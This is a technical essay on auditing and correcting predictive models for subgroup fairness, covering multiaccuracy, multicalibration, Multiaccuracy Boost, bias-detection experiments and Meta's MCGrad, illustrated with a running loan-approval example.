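Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, construct an example in which a bank takes a secret weighted sum of each applicant's features and divides the range of sums into narrow stripes of equal width. The bank approves people in every other stripe, with a little random noise, so it approves half of all applicants. One group contains everyone whose sum is above a point near the start of an approved stripe, and a second contains everyone whose sum is below a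 point further along the same stripe. Together the groups include every applicant, and they overlap only between those two points, where the bank approves nearly everyone. Adding up each group's excess approvals, meaning those beyond half its members, counts the people in the overlap twice. The total is therefore above zero, so at least one group has an approval rate above one half.

Anyone who knows the weights can immediately write down both groups. Without them, telling the bank's decisions from coin flips is a version of *learning with errors*, a problem assumed to be hard in much of modern cryptography. Hsu and colleagues show that under this assumption, an efficient auditor can't tell whether an unfairly treated group exists, let alone identify it. This holds even though the features follow a bell curve, which is about the easiest kind of data to audit.

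If a bank did this on purpose, an auditor with white-box access might find the weights in the code. To keep the targeting secret, the bank also can't choose its victims by anything an auditor can look up. For example, the residents of R share an address, so a rule that singled them out would no longer look random.

### How far ordinary methods go

Kearns and colleagues argue that auditing can still work in practice despite the hardness result, because logistic regression, neural networks and similar methods often learn well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence between learning and auditing applies to each population separately, so a method that can learn on a particular data set can also audit there. They tested this on a data set about crime in American communities, using linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups among the infinitely many that a weighted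 sum of 18 protected attributes could define. They reported that the method was effective.

Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression is not guaranteed, even in principle, to find an unfair group that exists. They make a similar complaint about commercial optimisation software, which is fast partly because it takes shortcuts and can wrongly report that a problem has no solution. An auditor who accepted that report would certify a bank because of a software error.

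*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) treats flagging particular subgroups for a violation and certifying a bound that covers all subgroups as separate tasks. Ordinary learning methods are well suited to flagging, because the auditor can use a fresh sample to confirm or refute a suspected violation, however the subgroup was found. They fall short at certifying, because a failed search may only mean that the method was weak.

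Hsu and colleagues' own approach can certify fairness, but only in a narrow setting. They assume that the features follow a bell curve, and they consider only groups defined by a weighted sum of the features with the cutoff exactly at the centre of the population. For these groups, their algorithm comes within any chosen margin of error of the worst unfairness. For a fixed margin, its running time is polynomial in the number of features. Other researchers have found ways to test whether data has the properties that such algorithms rely on. If the data passes those tests and the audit finds no significant harm, the result guarantees that none of these groups is significantly harmed.

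However, the guarantee covers only cuts through the centre of a bell curve, which always take half of the population, while R is 2% of it. A cut away from the centre could isolate a smaller group, but the paper proves that this case is hard. Its algorithm also compares approval rates instead of residuals, and loan files full of yes-or-no features don't follow a bell curve.

### Errors that are hard to measure

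For multiaccuracy, the learning problem is the only computational obstacle. An auditor with a tool that finds the best-fitting function in a class can run it once, with the residuals as weights, to find the test that the bank's scores fail by the most. But multicalibration also requires the scores to be right among the people in each subset who share a score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that just estimating how far a given predictor violates multicalibration can be intractable even when learning over the class is easy.

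The search is difficult because the auditor doesn't know the signs of the errors in advance. For a given subset, the auditor adds up the sizes of the errors at every score, so an overestimate at 0.3 and an underestimate at 0.7 both count against the bank. To find the worst subset with a learning tool, the auditor first has to guess which scores are too high and which are too low. With 100 possible scores, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to guess.

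Okoroafor shows that no shortcut works in general. The proof turns a network into an auditing problem in which each point is a score and the guessed signs divide the points into two sets. Measuring the error then means cutting as many of the network's links as possible, a problem known as MAX-CUT. Getting within some fixed percentage of the answer is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. This holds even for classes where finding the best-fitting function takes a single pass through the data.

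A regulator checking somebody else's model may have a harder job than a bank building its own, since a bank with the right learning tool can efficiently build a multicalibrated predictor for these same classes. Okoroafor offers the regulator two options. It can estimate the error roughly, which for 100 scores takes fewer than 400 runs of the learning tool but may understate the error by up to a factor of ten. Or it can measure a stricter quantity, the *swap error*, which picks the worst subset separately at each score and takes 200 runs. A low swap error proves that the ordinary error is low, but a high one is inconclusive because, with 100 scores, the swap error can be 100 times the ordinary error.

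Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor can lack the information needed to estimate some measures. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026), Derhake, Devic and colleagues proved that in some cases no finite sample is enough to estimate how much a predictor would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of borrower, with true repayment rates of 20%, 80% and 20%, and the bank gives everyone a score of 0.5. The auditor checks two overlapping groups, one made up of the first and second kinds and the other of the second and third. Half of each group repays, so the bank's scores are perfectly multicalibrated and their distance from multicalibration is zero. Now raise the third kind's rate to 20.01%. The only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is now the one that gives everybody their true probability,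 so the distance jumps to about 0.3 on average, and it would do so however small the increase. The auditor can't prove from a sample that a rate is exactly 20%, and so can't rule out the larger distance.

An audit with a tolerance avoids this problem. The bank's average residual in the second group moves from zero to −0.00005, and the bank passes in both cases.

Derhake and colleagues also looked at the distance to calibration in the worst single group. This distance can be small even when the nearest predictor that halves it is very different from the current one, so a small distance doesn't mean that a small repair is enough. They propose two replacements that an auditor can estimate and that don't have this problem. One smooths out the sudden jumps. The other measures the distance to a predictor that is also calibrated on the intersections of the groups. In the example, these intersections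 would include the second kind of borrower on its own, so a score of 0.5 for people who repay 80% of the time would clearly fail.

### Audits that choose their next case

So far, the auditor has drawn one big random sample. This is wasteful when labels are expensive, because 99 of every 100 applicants provide no information about R's repayers. An auditor who suspects harm in R would rather label a few of its residents, look at the results, and decide whether to continue there or move on. But an auditor who keeps repeating an ordinary significance test as labels come in will eventually get a significant result, even if the model is fine.

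Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The claim under test is that the model meets some minimum standard in every subgroup above a certain size. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each new case, picks a subgroup and bets that the model performs badly there. The odds are set so that the auditor can't expect to gain if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, whatever the auditor bets on and whenever it stops. An auditor that reaches 20 units can therefore reject the claim at the usual 5% level.

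Suppose the bank claims that at least 80% of its decisions are right in every subgroup that makes up 1% or more of applicants. The auditor bets that the figure in R is only 50%. Each wrong decision multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each right one by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. In version A, every decision in R is wrong, so the total reaches 39 after four residents and the audit ends. In version B, half of the decisions there are right, and the audit takes about 14 residents on average. Zhou and colleagues report that in their experiments the method sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

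The savings depend on knowing where to look. An auditor who bets on the wrong districts loses money and learns little about R. The auditor must also be able to sample residents of R at random and learn whether they would have repaid. Learning this about people the bank refused may be the most expensive part.

Running out of candidate subgroups doesn't show that the model is sound, so Zhou and colleagues also test a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will reach a failing subgroup within a set budget. If the evidence counts against this claim, the model passes this audit. They prove that a pass certifies the model for every subgroup above the minimum size only if the budget is large enough and the strategy is guaranteed to find a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

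Plain random sampling with a good enough learning method eventually meets that condition. If a secret rule hides the subset, this may take too long to be practical, because the auditor still has to solve the same learning problem to know where to bet.

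## Correcting the predictor, and what experiments found

An auditor who has trained a model to predict the bank's errors can also use it to fix them. If the model predicts that some people's scores are too low, the auditor can raise them and audit again. Kim and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called *Multiaccuracy Boost*. It changes only the bank's outputs, so anyone with black-box access and some labelled applicants can run it, including a customer who buys scores from a company that won't retrain its model.

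### The algorithm step by step

Each round repeats the audit from the previous section and then adjusts the scores. The low scorers are always the people whom the bank originally scored at ½ or below, even if their scores have since risen:

1. Draw a fresh labelled sample and train the three error models (for everyone, low scorers and high scorers) on the current scores.
2. Keep the error model h with the largest average of h(x) · (f(x) − y(x)).
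3. If that value is at most α, stop and return the current scores.
4. Otherwise, adjust the scores of the people that error model covers, and start another round.

The adjustment changes a person's odds of repaying, f(x)/(1 − f(x)):

new odds = old odds × e^(−η·h(x))

The step size η controls how far each round moves the scores. Where the bank underrates people, h is negative and their odds go up. Multiplying the odds keeps every score between 0 and 1, but a score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change, because its odds are zero or infinite. A hostile bank could exploit this by giving its victims a score of exactly 0. The auditor can prevent this by first moving such scores slightly away from 0 or 1.

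In version A, an auditor who knows only addresses and scores can repair the district R. Suppose the samples are large enough to ignore noise, η is 1, and the error model is the decision tree from the previous section. The algorithm then alternates between R's low scorers, who all repay, and its high scorers, who all default:

| Updates on each side | Score of R's repayers | Score of R's defaulters | Largest value |
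|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.0014 |

With a tolerance of 0.002, the algorithm stops after four updates on each side. If the bank lends to people who score above 0.6, it now makes the right decision about all 200 residents, and everyone else's score has moved by less than 0.01. But with a tolerance of 0.005, the algorithm stops after two updates on each side, when R's repayers still score below 0.6 and its defaulters still score above. The predictor passes the audit even though no decision in R has changed.

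### Why it has to stop

The proof that the algorithm ends uses the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log f(x) for a person who repays and −log(1 − f(x)) for one who defaults. It is close to zero for a confident correct score and very large for a confident wrong one. Kim and colleagues show that an update lowers the average loss by at least

η·v − η²

where v is the true value of the test behind the update. Suppose that the auditor's estimates are accurate to within α/4, and that it updates only when the estimated value is at least 3α/4. Then v is at least α/2. Setting η to α/4 makes the drop at least α/4 × (α/2 − α/4), or α²/16. The loss can't fall below zero, so if it starts at L, there can be at most 16L/α² updates.

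This limit is very loose. Version A starts with an average loss of about 0.325, so a tolerance of 0.002 gives a limit of 1.3 million updates, compared with the eight in the table. Much of the difference comes from the step size, which is 0.0005 in the proof and 1 in the table. Kim and colleagues also used a step of 1 in one experiment.

They also describe a faster variant that trains the error model on the slope of the loss instead of the residual. The slope is −1/f(x) for a repayer and 1/(1 − f(x)) for a defaulter, so a repayer with a score of 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9. If the learner approximates these slopes well, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

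Getting enough fresh data is a bigger practical problem than the number of rounds. Eight updates and a final check require nine samples of 3,000 people each, or 27,000 labelled applicants, but the bank in the example has only 10,000. Reusing one sample is risky because each correction depends on the results of the previous round, so the corrections gradually fit the sample's noise.

Kim and colleagues suggest putting all the data in one batch and adding random noise to reduce this overfitting. Later work has improved the theory of reusing data. *Multicalibration Boosting* derives a bound under which the sample has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, rather than in proportion to it. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies a related goal, a predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best simple rule for that group. Its method adds noise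 to each decision about which group to fix, so no single person's data can influence the sequence of fixes much. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data with this method, compared with eight times for the one it builds on.

*Multicalibration Boosting* also bounds the violations that can remain when the algorithm stops. Suppose the learner always finds a test at least a fraction κ as strong as the best one available. If the algorithm stops at a tolerance of α, no test has a violation above 2α/κ (4α when κ = ½), after scaling all tests to the same size. This bound covers every weighted sum of the tests that the learner can produce, which may be a much richer class than the tests themselves. If a bank picks its victims by a secret rule that the learner cannot detect, κ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

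### What the correction can damage

Raising some people's scores can create new mistakes elsewhere. Kim and colleagues limit this with a theorem they call "do no harm". Take a subset T with mass at least γ, and suppose that the auditor tests for T and its reverse with a tolerance α no larger than βγ. Then

new error rate on T ≤ 3 × old error rate on T + 4β

The factor of three arises because errors can cancel. Suppose that, of the members of T whom the bank originally scored above ½, a share τ default. The corrected predictor passes the audit, so it can't underrate this group by more than a small amount b on average. Each repayer it has wrongly moved to ½ or below adds at least ½ to the underrating, and each defaulter can cancel at most 1. The share of wrongly moved repayers is therefore at most 2(τ + b). The defaulters may still have high scores, and counting them as errors too brings the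 bound on the group's error rate to 3τ + 2b. The same argument applies to the low scorers, and combining the two gives the theorem.

The name "do no harm" overstates this guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.002, it allows the error rate for applicants outside S to rise from 10% to 31%, and the rate for a subset the size of R to rise from 0% to 40%. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice, but some error rates did rise in their own experiments.

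### The 2018 face experiments

Kim and colleagues wanted to recreate the conditions of Gender Shades, a study of commercial systems that were much worse at recognising the sex of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men. They trained a neural network to classify faces by sex on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and its accuracy on similar photographs was 98.4%. They then corrected it using two other collections. LFW+a had roughly the same mix of people as the celebrity photographs. PPB was balanced by sex and skin colour but was much smaller, with 855 photographs for the audit and 415 for the final test. The auditor did not use race or sex as features, and it worked from a compressed encoding of each photograph instead of the network's inner workings.

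For comparison, they also retrained the network's last two layers on the same audit photographs, which requires white-box access. The error rates were:

| Group | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a: women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a: men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a: black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| LFW+a: black men | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| PPB: dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
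| PPB: light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| PPB: dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| PPB: light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The algorithm took seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB. It roughly halved the error rate for women on LFW+a and cut the rate for dark-skinned women on PPB by more than two-thirds. A few hundred labelled photographs were enough to correct a network trained on hundreds of thousands.

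Kim and colleagues write that the method doesn't harm groups that the model already classified well, but on LFW+a the error rate for men more than quadrupled. Men made up 79% of the 6,880 test photographs, so the correction removed about 170 mistakes among women and added about 135 among men. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. But the weighted average of the error rates for men and women after the correction is 4.9%, so if those rates are right, the 4.1% figure is wrong.

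Retraining did better overall on both collections, but Multiaccuracy Boost did better for black women on LFW+a. It made 12 mistakes to retraining's 17, but the test included only about 147 black women, so the difference could easily be luck. Kim and colleagues also repeated the PPB comparison with smaller audit sets, and their method could outperform retraining when labelled photographs were very scarce. An auditor without white-box access can't retrain the network anyway.

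The discrepancy in the overall error rate also affects the comparison of features. Kim and colleagues report that the general encoding gave the best results, and on PPB it did have the lowest overall error. On LFW+a, it had a lower error rate for women than features from the network's last two layers (11.3%, against 12.6% and 13.6%) but a higher one for men (3.2%, against 2.4% and 2.6%). If its overall error was really 4.9%, it was no better overall than one of those layers and slightly worse than the other.

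### Predicting income and disease

The income experiment ran for 50 rounds, and the auditor had data on 3,017 people. The original model was a small neural network trained on about 27,000 other people. On a separate test set of 15,060 people, the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and it fell for every group that Kim and colleagues reported. White men gained the most, with their error rate falling from 24.9% to 18.3%, while the rate for black women fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%. White men had the highest error rate to begin with, so the algorithm worked as intended, but the result looks more like a general repair of a mediocre model than protection for a minority. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor training of their original models may explain some of their results, though they doubt it explains all of them.

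They also trained a separate network for each combination of race and sex on the same audit data. These networks had an overall error rate of 19.7%, no better than the original, even though they required information the auditor didn't have. Splitting 3,017 people four ways leaves too few in each group to train a network from scratch. Multiaccuracy Boost needs less data because it keeps the original model and learns only the corrections.

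The last experiment is closer to subset targeting. Kim and colleagues took the health records of 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and invented a disease whose relationship to the records differed across four groups defined by age and sex. A model trained on 32,000 of these people, without their age or sex, was wrong about 36.8% of older women, compared with 18.9% of people overall. The invented rule for older women was the simplest of the four, but they were the smallest group, and the model had mostly learned the other rules. An audit with 4,000 people, again without age or sex, reduced the error rate for older women to 26.5%. Training a separate model for each group gave them an error rate of 37.6%.

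In all of these cases, the bias was an accident of training, and the auditor's features carried a lot of information about who the victims were. The theory covers a predictor chosen by an adversary, but the experiments don't test one. A hostile bank could pick a subset that the auditor's features describe badly, give the victims scores just low enough to disqualify them from a loan, or keep the total error below α.

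### Detecting planted bias

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, planted bias on purpose. They took the features of defendants in the COMPAS data and generated artificial outcomes and predictions, so they knew exactly where the predictions were wrong. In each of 100 datasets, they picked a protected class and a random subgroup of it, defined by values of two other features. They made the model overestimate the subgroup's risk by either raising the predicted odds for everyone in it or lowering their true odds.

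They then compared three detectors. One was the auditor from Multiaccuracy Boost, and another was GerryFair, software based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. The third was their own method, *Conditional Bias Scan* (CBS), which works in three stages:

- It estimates what the predictions or outcomes for each member of the protected class would be if membership made no difference, using similar people outside the class.
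- It searches for the subgroup that departs furthest from those estimates, by optimising one feature at a time from many random starting points.
- It repeats the search on shuffled data to see how often chance alone would produce such a large departure.

Boxer and colleagues scored each detector by the overlap between the subgroup it flagged and the real one, meaning the number of people in both divided by the number in either. An auditor who flagged all of R plus 200 other people would score 0.5. All four versions of CBS beat Multiaccuracy Boost and GerryFair when the bias affected only part of the protected class, which is the case that matters for subset targeting. When the bias affected the entire class, Multiaccuracy Boost caught up, and so did GerryFair in one of the two settings.

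The test favoured CBS in some ways. CBS's inventors ran the comparison and had to modify the other two methods to make them comparable. The planted subgroups were also combinations of feature values, which is what CBS looks for, and Boxer and colleagues note that real bias may be messier. Overlap is also a demanding measure for Multiaccuracy Boost, which can correct scores well without clearly identifying the harmed subgroup. But a regulator needs to identify that subgroup to tell a bank whom it has harmed.

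The comparison also showed how detectors can raise false alarms. Boxer and colleagues raised a subgroup's true and predicted risk together, so that the predictions stayed accurate. Multiaccuracy Boost and GerryFair did not flag the subgroup, but the versions of CBS that compare predictions among people with the same outcome did, for the same reason that calibrated scores produce unequal error rates when base rates differ.

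Every planted error was in the same direction, as in disguised redlining. A harder test would use Version A, where errors within the district cancel out, or a subgroup that somebody chose after studying the detector. Random planting measures how well an auditor finds bias that nobody designed to evade the audit.

### Whether ordinary training does as well

Data that an auditor uses for corrections could instead have helped train the original model. In the income experiment, the 3,017 audit cases would have increased the training set by 11%, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would have helped as much as the corrections did.

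Hansen, Devic and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They studied algorithms for multicalibration, a stricter standard, so their results apply only indirectly to multiaccuracy. They ran these algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two of text and two of images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, the corrections did not improve calibration in the worst-off subgroup beyond what training alone achieved. They could help with large image and language models, and with model types that tend to be badly calibrated.

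Hansen and colleagues also found the algorithms very sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting. Sometimes a standard calibration method that ignores subgroups did nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to rounding, because most of these algorithms round scores to a limited number of values at every step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids this rounding. In some of its experiments, ordinary training had left little to fix, but corrections generally reduced the error further.

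A bank can't assume that an accurate model treats every subset well. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting*, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) often predicted better overall than a simple linear model but had larger biases in some subgroups. Auditors that used trees or linear models corrected these biases much better than one that only shifted everyone in a score range by the same amount. Dividing people into more groups and score ranges improved calibration but could slightly worsen overall accuracy, and running too many rounds of correction led to overfitting. Choosing the number of rounds by cross-validation (repeatedly testing on data held back from fitting) worked reliably.

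The largest practical test is at Meta, which uses the correction method described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) on hundreds of models that together make over a million predictions per second. Like Multiaccuracy Boost, the method trains decision trees to correct the current scores over several rounds. It also gives the trees the current score as an input, so they can find errors that affect only people in a certain score range. It stops when another round would make predictions worse on held-back data, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

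On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst subgroup miscalibration by 56% on average, while the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4%. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% and 36%. The older algorithm had these groups as inputs and MCGrad did not.

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that standard calibration is often competitive. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of starting model. On the public datasets, Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, which is simpler than a neural network and leaves more errors to correct. Several of their datasets also had over a million records, and Hansen and colleagues found that corrections work best with plenty of data.

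In 27 live tests, Meta compared its existing models, which already had a standard calibration step, with versions that used MCGrad. The MCGrad version was significantly better in 24. On a second platform, MCGrad reduced the cross-entropy loss of 89% of 120 models, and of 80% of 65 models in a later period. These results are good evidence that such corrections can improve a mature commercial system. They are much weaker evidence that people in small subsets were treated more fairly, because the production tests measured performance over all users.

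Some models got worse despite the safeguard, and in the later period the calibration error of the worst-affected tenth rose by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the failures to engineers' mistakes, such as training on one population and testing on another. An auditor who used the bank's own loan records to correct version A would run the same risk and would lower scores across the district, because R's repayers never got loans.

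## Stronger guarantees and the harms each one blocks

A test for average bias in the district R finds nothing wrong in either version of the example, because the bank's errors in R cancel out in version A, and the bank assigns everyone in R the district's true repayment rate in version B. Researchers have proposed several stronger guarantees. Each needs more data, computing time or human effort than multiaccuracy, or sacrifices more accuracy. We first assume that the auditor can identify R's residents but can't see their credit histories.

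### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires calibration on every subset in the class. For every subset T in C and every score v, it demands that

|E[f(x) − p\*(x) | x in T, f(x) = v]| ≤ α

where p\*(x) is again the true probability that x repays. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a share α of each subset, because only a handful of people may have a particular score. They also measure the error relative to the number of people who share the score, not the whole population. Otherwise, a bank could give each of R's repayers a slightly different low score, and each error would be too small to count.

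The bank fails in version A because nobody in R with a score of 0.9 repays and everybody with a score of 0.1 does. Multiaccuracy Boost also catches this by searching low and high scorers separately, but errors can cancel among the low scorers or among the high scorers. Suppose the bank gives 0.1 to half of R's residents, of whom 40% repay, and 0.4 to the other half, of whom 10% repay. They are all low scorers, and their average residual is zero. Multicalibration checks each score separately and finds errors of −0.3 at 0.1 and +0.3 at 0.4.

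In version B, the bank passes because half of the people in R who score 0.5 repay. To catch the bank, the auditor needs a subset that at least roughly separates R's repayers from its defaulters. In the earlier case, where 80 of the 100 residents with a long credit history repay, the bank passes multiaccuracy at a tolerance of 0.005 but fails multicalibration with α = 0.1. Correcting the error would raise these residents' scores from 0.5 to 0.8, enough for a loan.

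The correction procedure examines one subset and one range of scores at a time. If the average score there is too far from the share of people who repay, it shifts the scores of everyone in that subset and range by the difference. It stops when no subset needs a shift, which must happen eventually because every shift brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount.

In version A, with a tolerance below 0.1, the procedure needs four shifts. The first two raise the scores of R's repayers from 0.1 to 1 and lower those of its defaulters from 0.9 to 0. This reveals errors in the rest of S that R's scores had masked. The 900 people there with a score of 0.9 all repay and the 900 with a score of 0.1 all default, so two more shifts move their scores to 1 and 0.

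Accuracy is not the main cost. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the procedure changes a model's scores a lot, the new scores are more accurate. The main cost is data. For a class C and a minimum mass γ, their methods need samples of the order of

- log |C| / (α² · γ) for accuracy in expectation;
- log |C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5) for multicalibration.

Halving the tolerance therefore takes four times as much data for accuracy in expectation but about 45 times as much for multicalibration. This is partly because each shift changes which people share a score, so the averages to check can't all be listed in advance. To reuse one sample safely, the procedure submits a guess for each average and gets a number back only if the guess is too far off. This reveals little about the individuals in the sample, which limits overfitting.

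### How much data multicalibration needs

Later work has greatly reduced the data requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error ε by summing the size of the bias at every score within a subset, weighted by mass, and taking the largest sum across subsets. For R in version A, the sum is 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.018. The paper proves that about 1/ε³ labelled cases are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, ignoring logarithmic factors. On the same measure, the original procedure needed about 1/ε⁷. Calibration on the whole population takes about 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, multicalibration therefore takes about a million cases and calibration on the whole population about ten thousand, ignoring constant factors.

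The proof uses a population with roughly 1/ε types of people, in which the chance of the outcome rises from one type to the next. To be multicalibrated on a fairly small collection of overlapping groups, a predictor must get the rate for nearly every type right. Estimating one type's rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, so estimating the rates for about 1/ε types takes about 1/ε³. With a fixed list of k groups, the number of cases needed falls back to about 1/ε², because people fall into at most 2^k combinations of groups and the predictor can use the average for each combination.

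The algorithm that reaches this rate produces a randomised predictor, so the same applicant could get different scores on different days. According to Okoroafor, Noarov and Roth removed the randomness while keeping the same dependence on ε. Their method goes through the subsets one by one, which is impossible for very large classes. Okoroafor's algorithm instead searches the class through a learning tool and needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that is about a hundred times as much data as going through the subsets. Okoroafor proves that, for classes this complex, no method can avoid needing the extra data if it can access the class only through a reasonable number of calls to such a tool.

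Small subsets remain a problem. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) grouped people with identical records in a standard income data set and found 37% of non-white people in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A minimum mass therefore excludes a larger share of the people the audit is supposed to protect. O'Neill and Costello also note that practical versions of multicalibration seldom consider more than two or three protected variables.

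### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Calibrated multiaccuracy is a less demanding compromise that keeps the tests of multiaccuracy and adds one calibration check on the whole population. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) studied what this check adds by comparing the predictor with simple yes-or-no rules in the class.

To see why the check matters, take four equally common types of applicant and a class that contains the rule "only type 1 repays", along with a test for the whole population:

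| Type | Outcome | Bank's score | The rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repays | 1 | Repays |
| 2 | Repays | 0 | Defaults |
| 3 | Defaults | 1 | Defaults |
| 4 | Defaults | 0 | Defaults |

The bank underrates type 2 and overrates type 3 by the same amount. The rule treats those two types alike, so the errors cancel and the bank is perfectly multiaccurate. The rule is correct for three-quarters of applicants, but half of the people with each bank score repay, so no way of using the scores predicts repayment better than a coin toss.

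Casacuberta and colleagues show that this can also happen with much richer classes. Suppose the bank approves each person with a probability equal to their score. If the best rule in the class is right about a share a of people, multiaccuracy alone guarantees only that the bank is right about a share 2a − 1. The guarantee is 80% if the best rule is right about 90% of people, and 50%, no better than chance, if it is right about 75%.

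This bank fails the calibration check because only half of the people with a score of 1 repay. A predictor that gives type 1 a score of 1 and everyone else ⅓ would pass both checks, and a cut-off of ½ would then give the same decisions as the rule. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, for any multiaccurate and calibrated predictor, a cut-off of ½ is at least as accurate as the best rule in the class, up to the tolerances. Calibrated scores far from ½ lead to decisions that are usually right. A bank could stay calibrated by giving everybody the average score, but multiaccuracy prevents this whenever a rule in the class predicts repayment.

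None of this protects R. In version A, 4,500 of the 5,000 applicants with a score of 0.9 repay, so the scores are calibrated overall, and the errors in R still cancel. Version B passes too. The guarantee concerns accuracy over all applicants, and R is only 2% of them. Multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee, that its decisions remain competitive even with those made by choosing a different rule from the class for each score.

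Calibrated multiaccuracy is attractive because it takes far less computation than multicalibration. If the learning tool finds tests with a correlation of at least 0.1 and the tolerance is also 0.1, multiaccuracy takes on the order of 100 calls to the tool, with or without the calibration check, while multicalibration takes on the order of a million. Casacuberta and colleagues add that standard software for regression and calibration is enough. The check does require more labelled data, though. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, earlier work had proved that a calibrated multiaccurate predictor needs at least about 1/ε^2.5 labelled cases if it isn't randomised.

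### Equal rates across many subgroups

Kearns and colleagues look at decisions instead of scores. For approval rates, their measure u, a subgroup's mass times its gap from the overall rate, may be at most α. For false positive rates, they use the gap in that rate and the mass of the subgroup's defaulters. False negative rates work the same way, with repayers. If R is one of the subgroups, the results are:

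| Rate compared | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.0098 |
| False positive | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| False negative | 0.0090 | 0.0088 |

With a tolerance of 0.005, comparing approval rates catches only version B, comparing false positive rates catches only version A, and comparing false negative rates catches both. The auditor doesn't need credit histories to make these comparisons, but the bank would fail in version B even if nobody could have told R's repayers from its defaulters.

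Kearns and colleagues train a model to meet such a standard by setting up a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor picks the subgroup with the largest violation. The Learner then picks the model that minimizes error plus a penalty for the gaps the Auditor has found. The result is a mixture of models, from which the bank would draw one at random for each applicant. When neither player can do better by changing strategy, this mixture is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraints. A fair mixture always exists, because a model that approves everyone treats all subgroups alike.

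One version of the game provably gets close to this point in a reasonable number of rounds, but each round requires solving many learning problems. Kearns and colleagues used a faster version in their experiment, called *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This version is guaranteed only to approach the point eventually.

The data covered 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner used all 122 features. The Auditor used the 18 protected ones, such as the racial make-up of the residents and the police, and income by race. Most runs had stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of about 30%. The fairest model had an error rate of about 21% and no measured violation in false positive rates. At the other extreme, a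 model with an error rate of 12% had a violation of 0.025.

A violation of 0.025 is fairly large. If a subgroup's low-crime communities make up a quarter of all communities, its false positive rate could be ten percentage points from the average. Removing the violation meant misclassifying about 180 more communities. Kearns and colleagues measured all this on their training data, and their Auditor used linear regression, so it may have missed some violations.

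### Equal rates or accurate scores

This loss of accuracy is the main objection to equal rates. The true probabilities usually don't give equal error rates, but they are multicalibrated for every possible class, so a bank never has to make its scores less accurate to achieve multicalibration.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make this case with the example of a company that predicts Tay-Sachs disease. Accurate predictions may give healthy Ashkenazi customers false alarms more often than other healthy customers. To equalise the rates, the company would have to warn fewer people at risk or warn more people in other groups. Multicalibration allows the false positive rates to differ.

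They also argue that adding subgroups can make equal rates less fair. In the earlier example, one community's most talented students choose a different field from the rest of the population's. Error rates might match across the two populations as a whole, but forcing them to match within each field would hurt qualified students from both. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, add that with a rich enough collection of subgroups, parity may be achievable only by making trivial predictions or deliberately bad ones for some groups.

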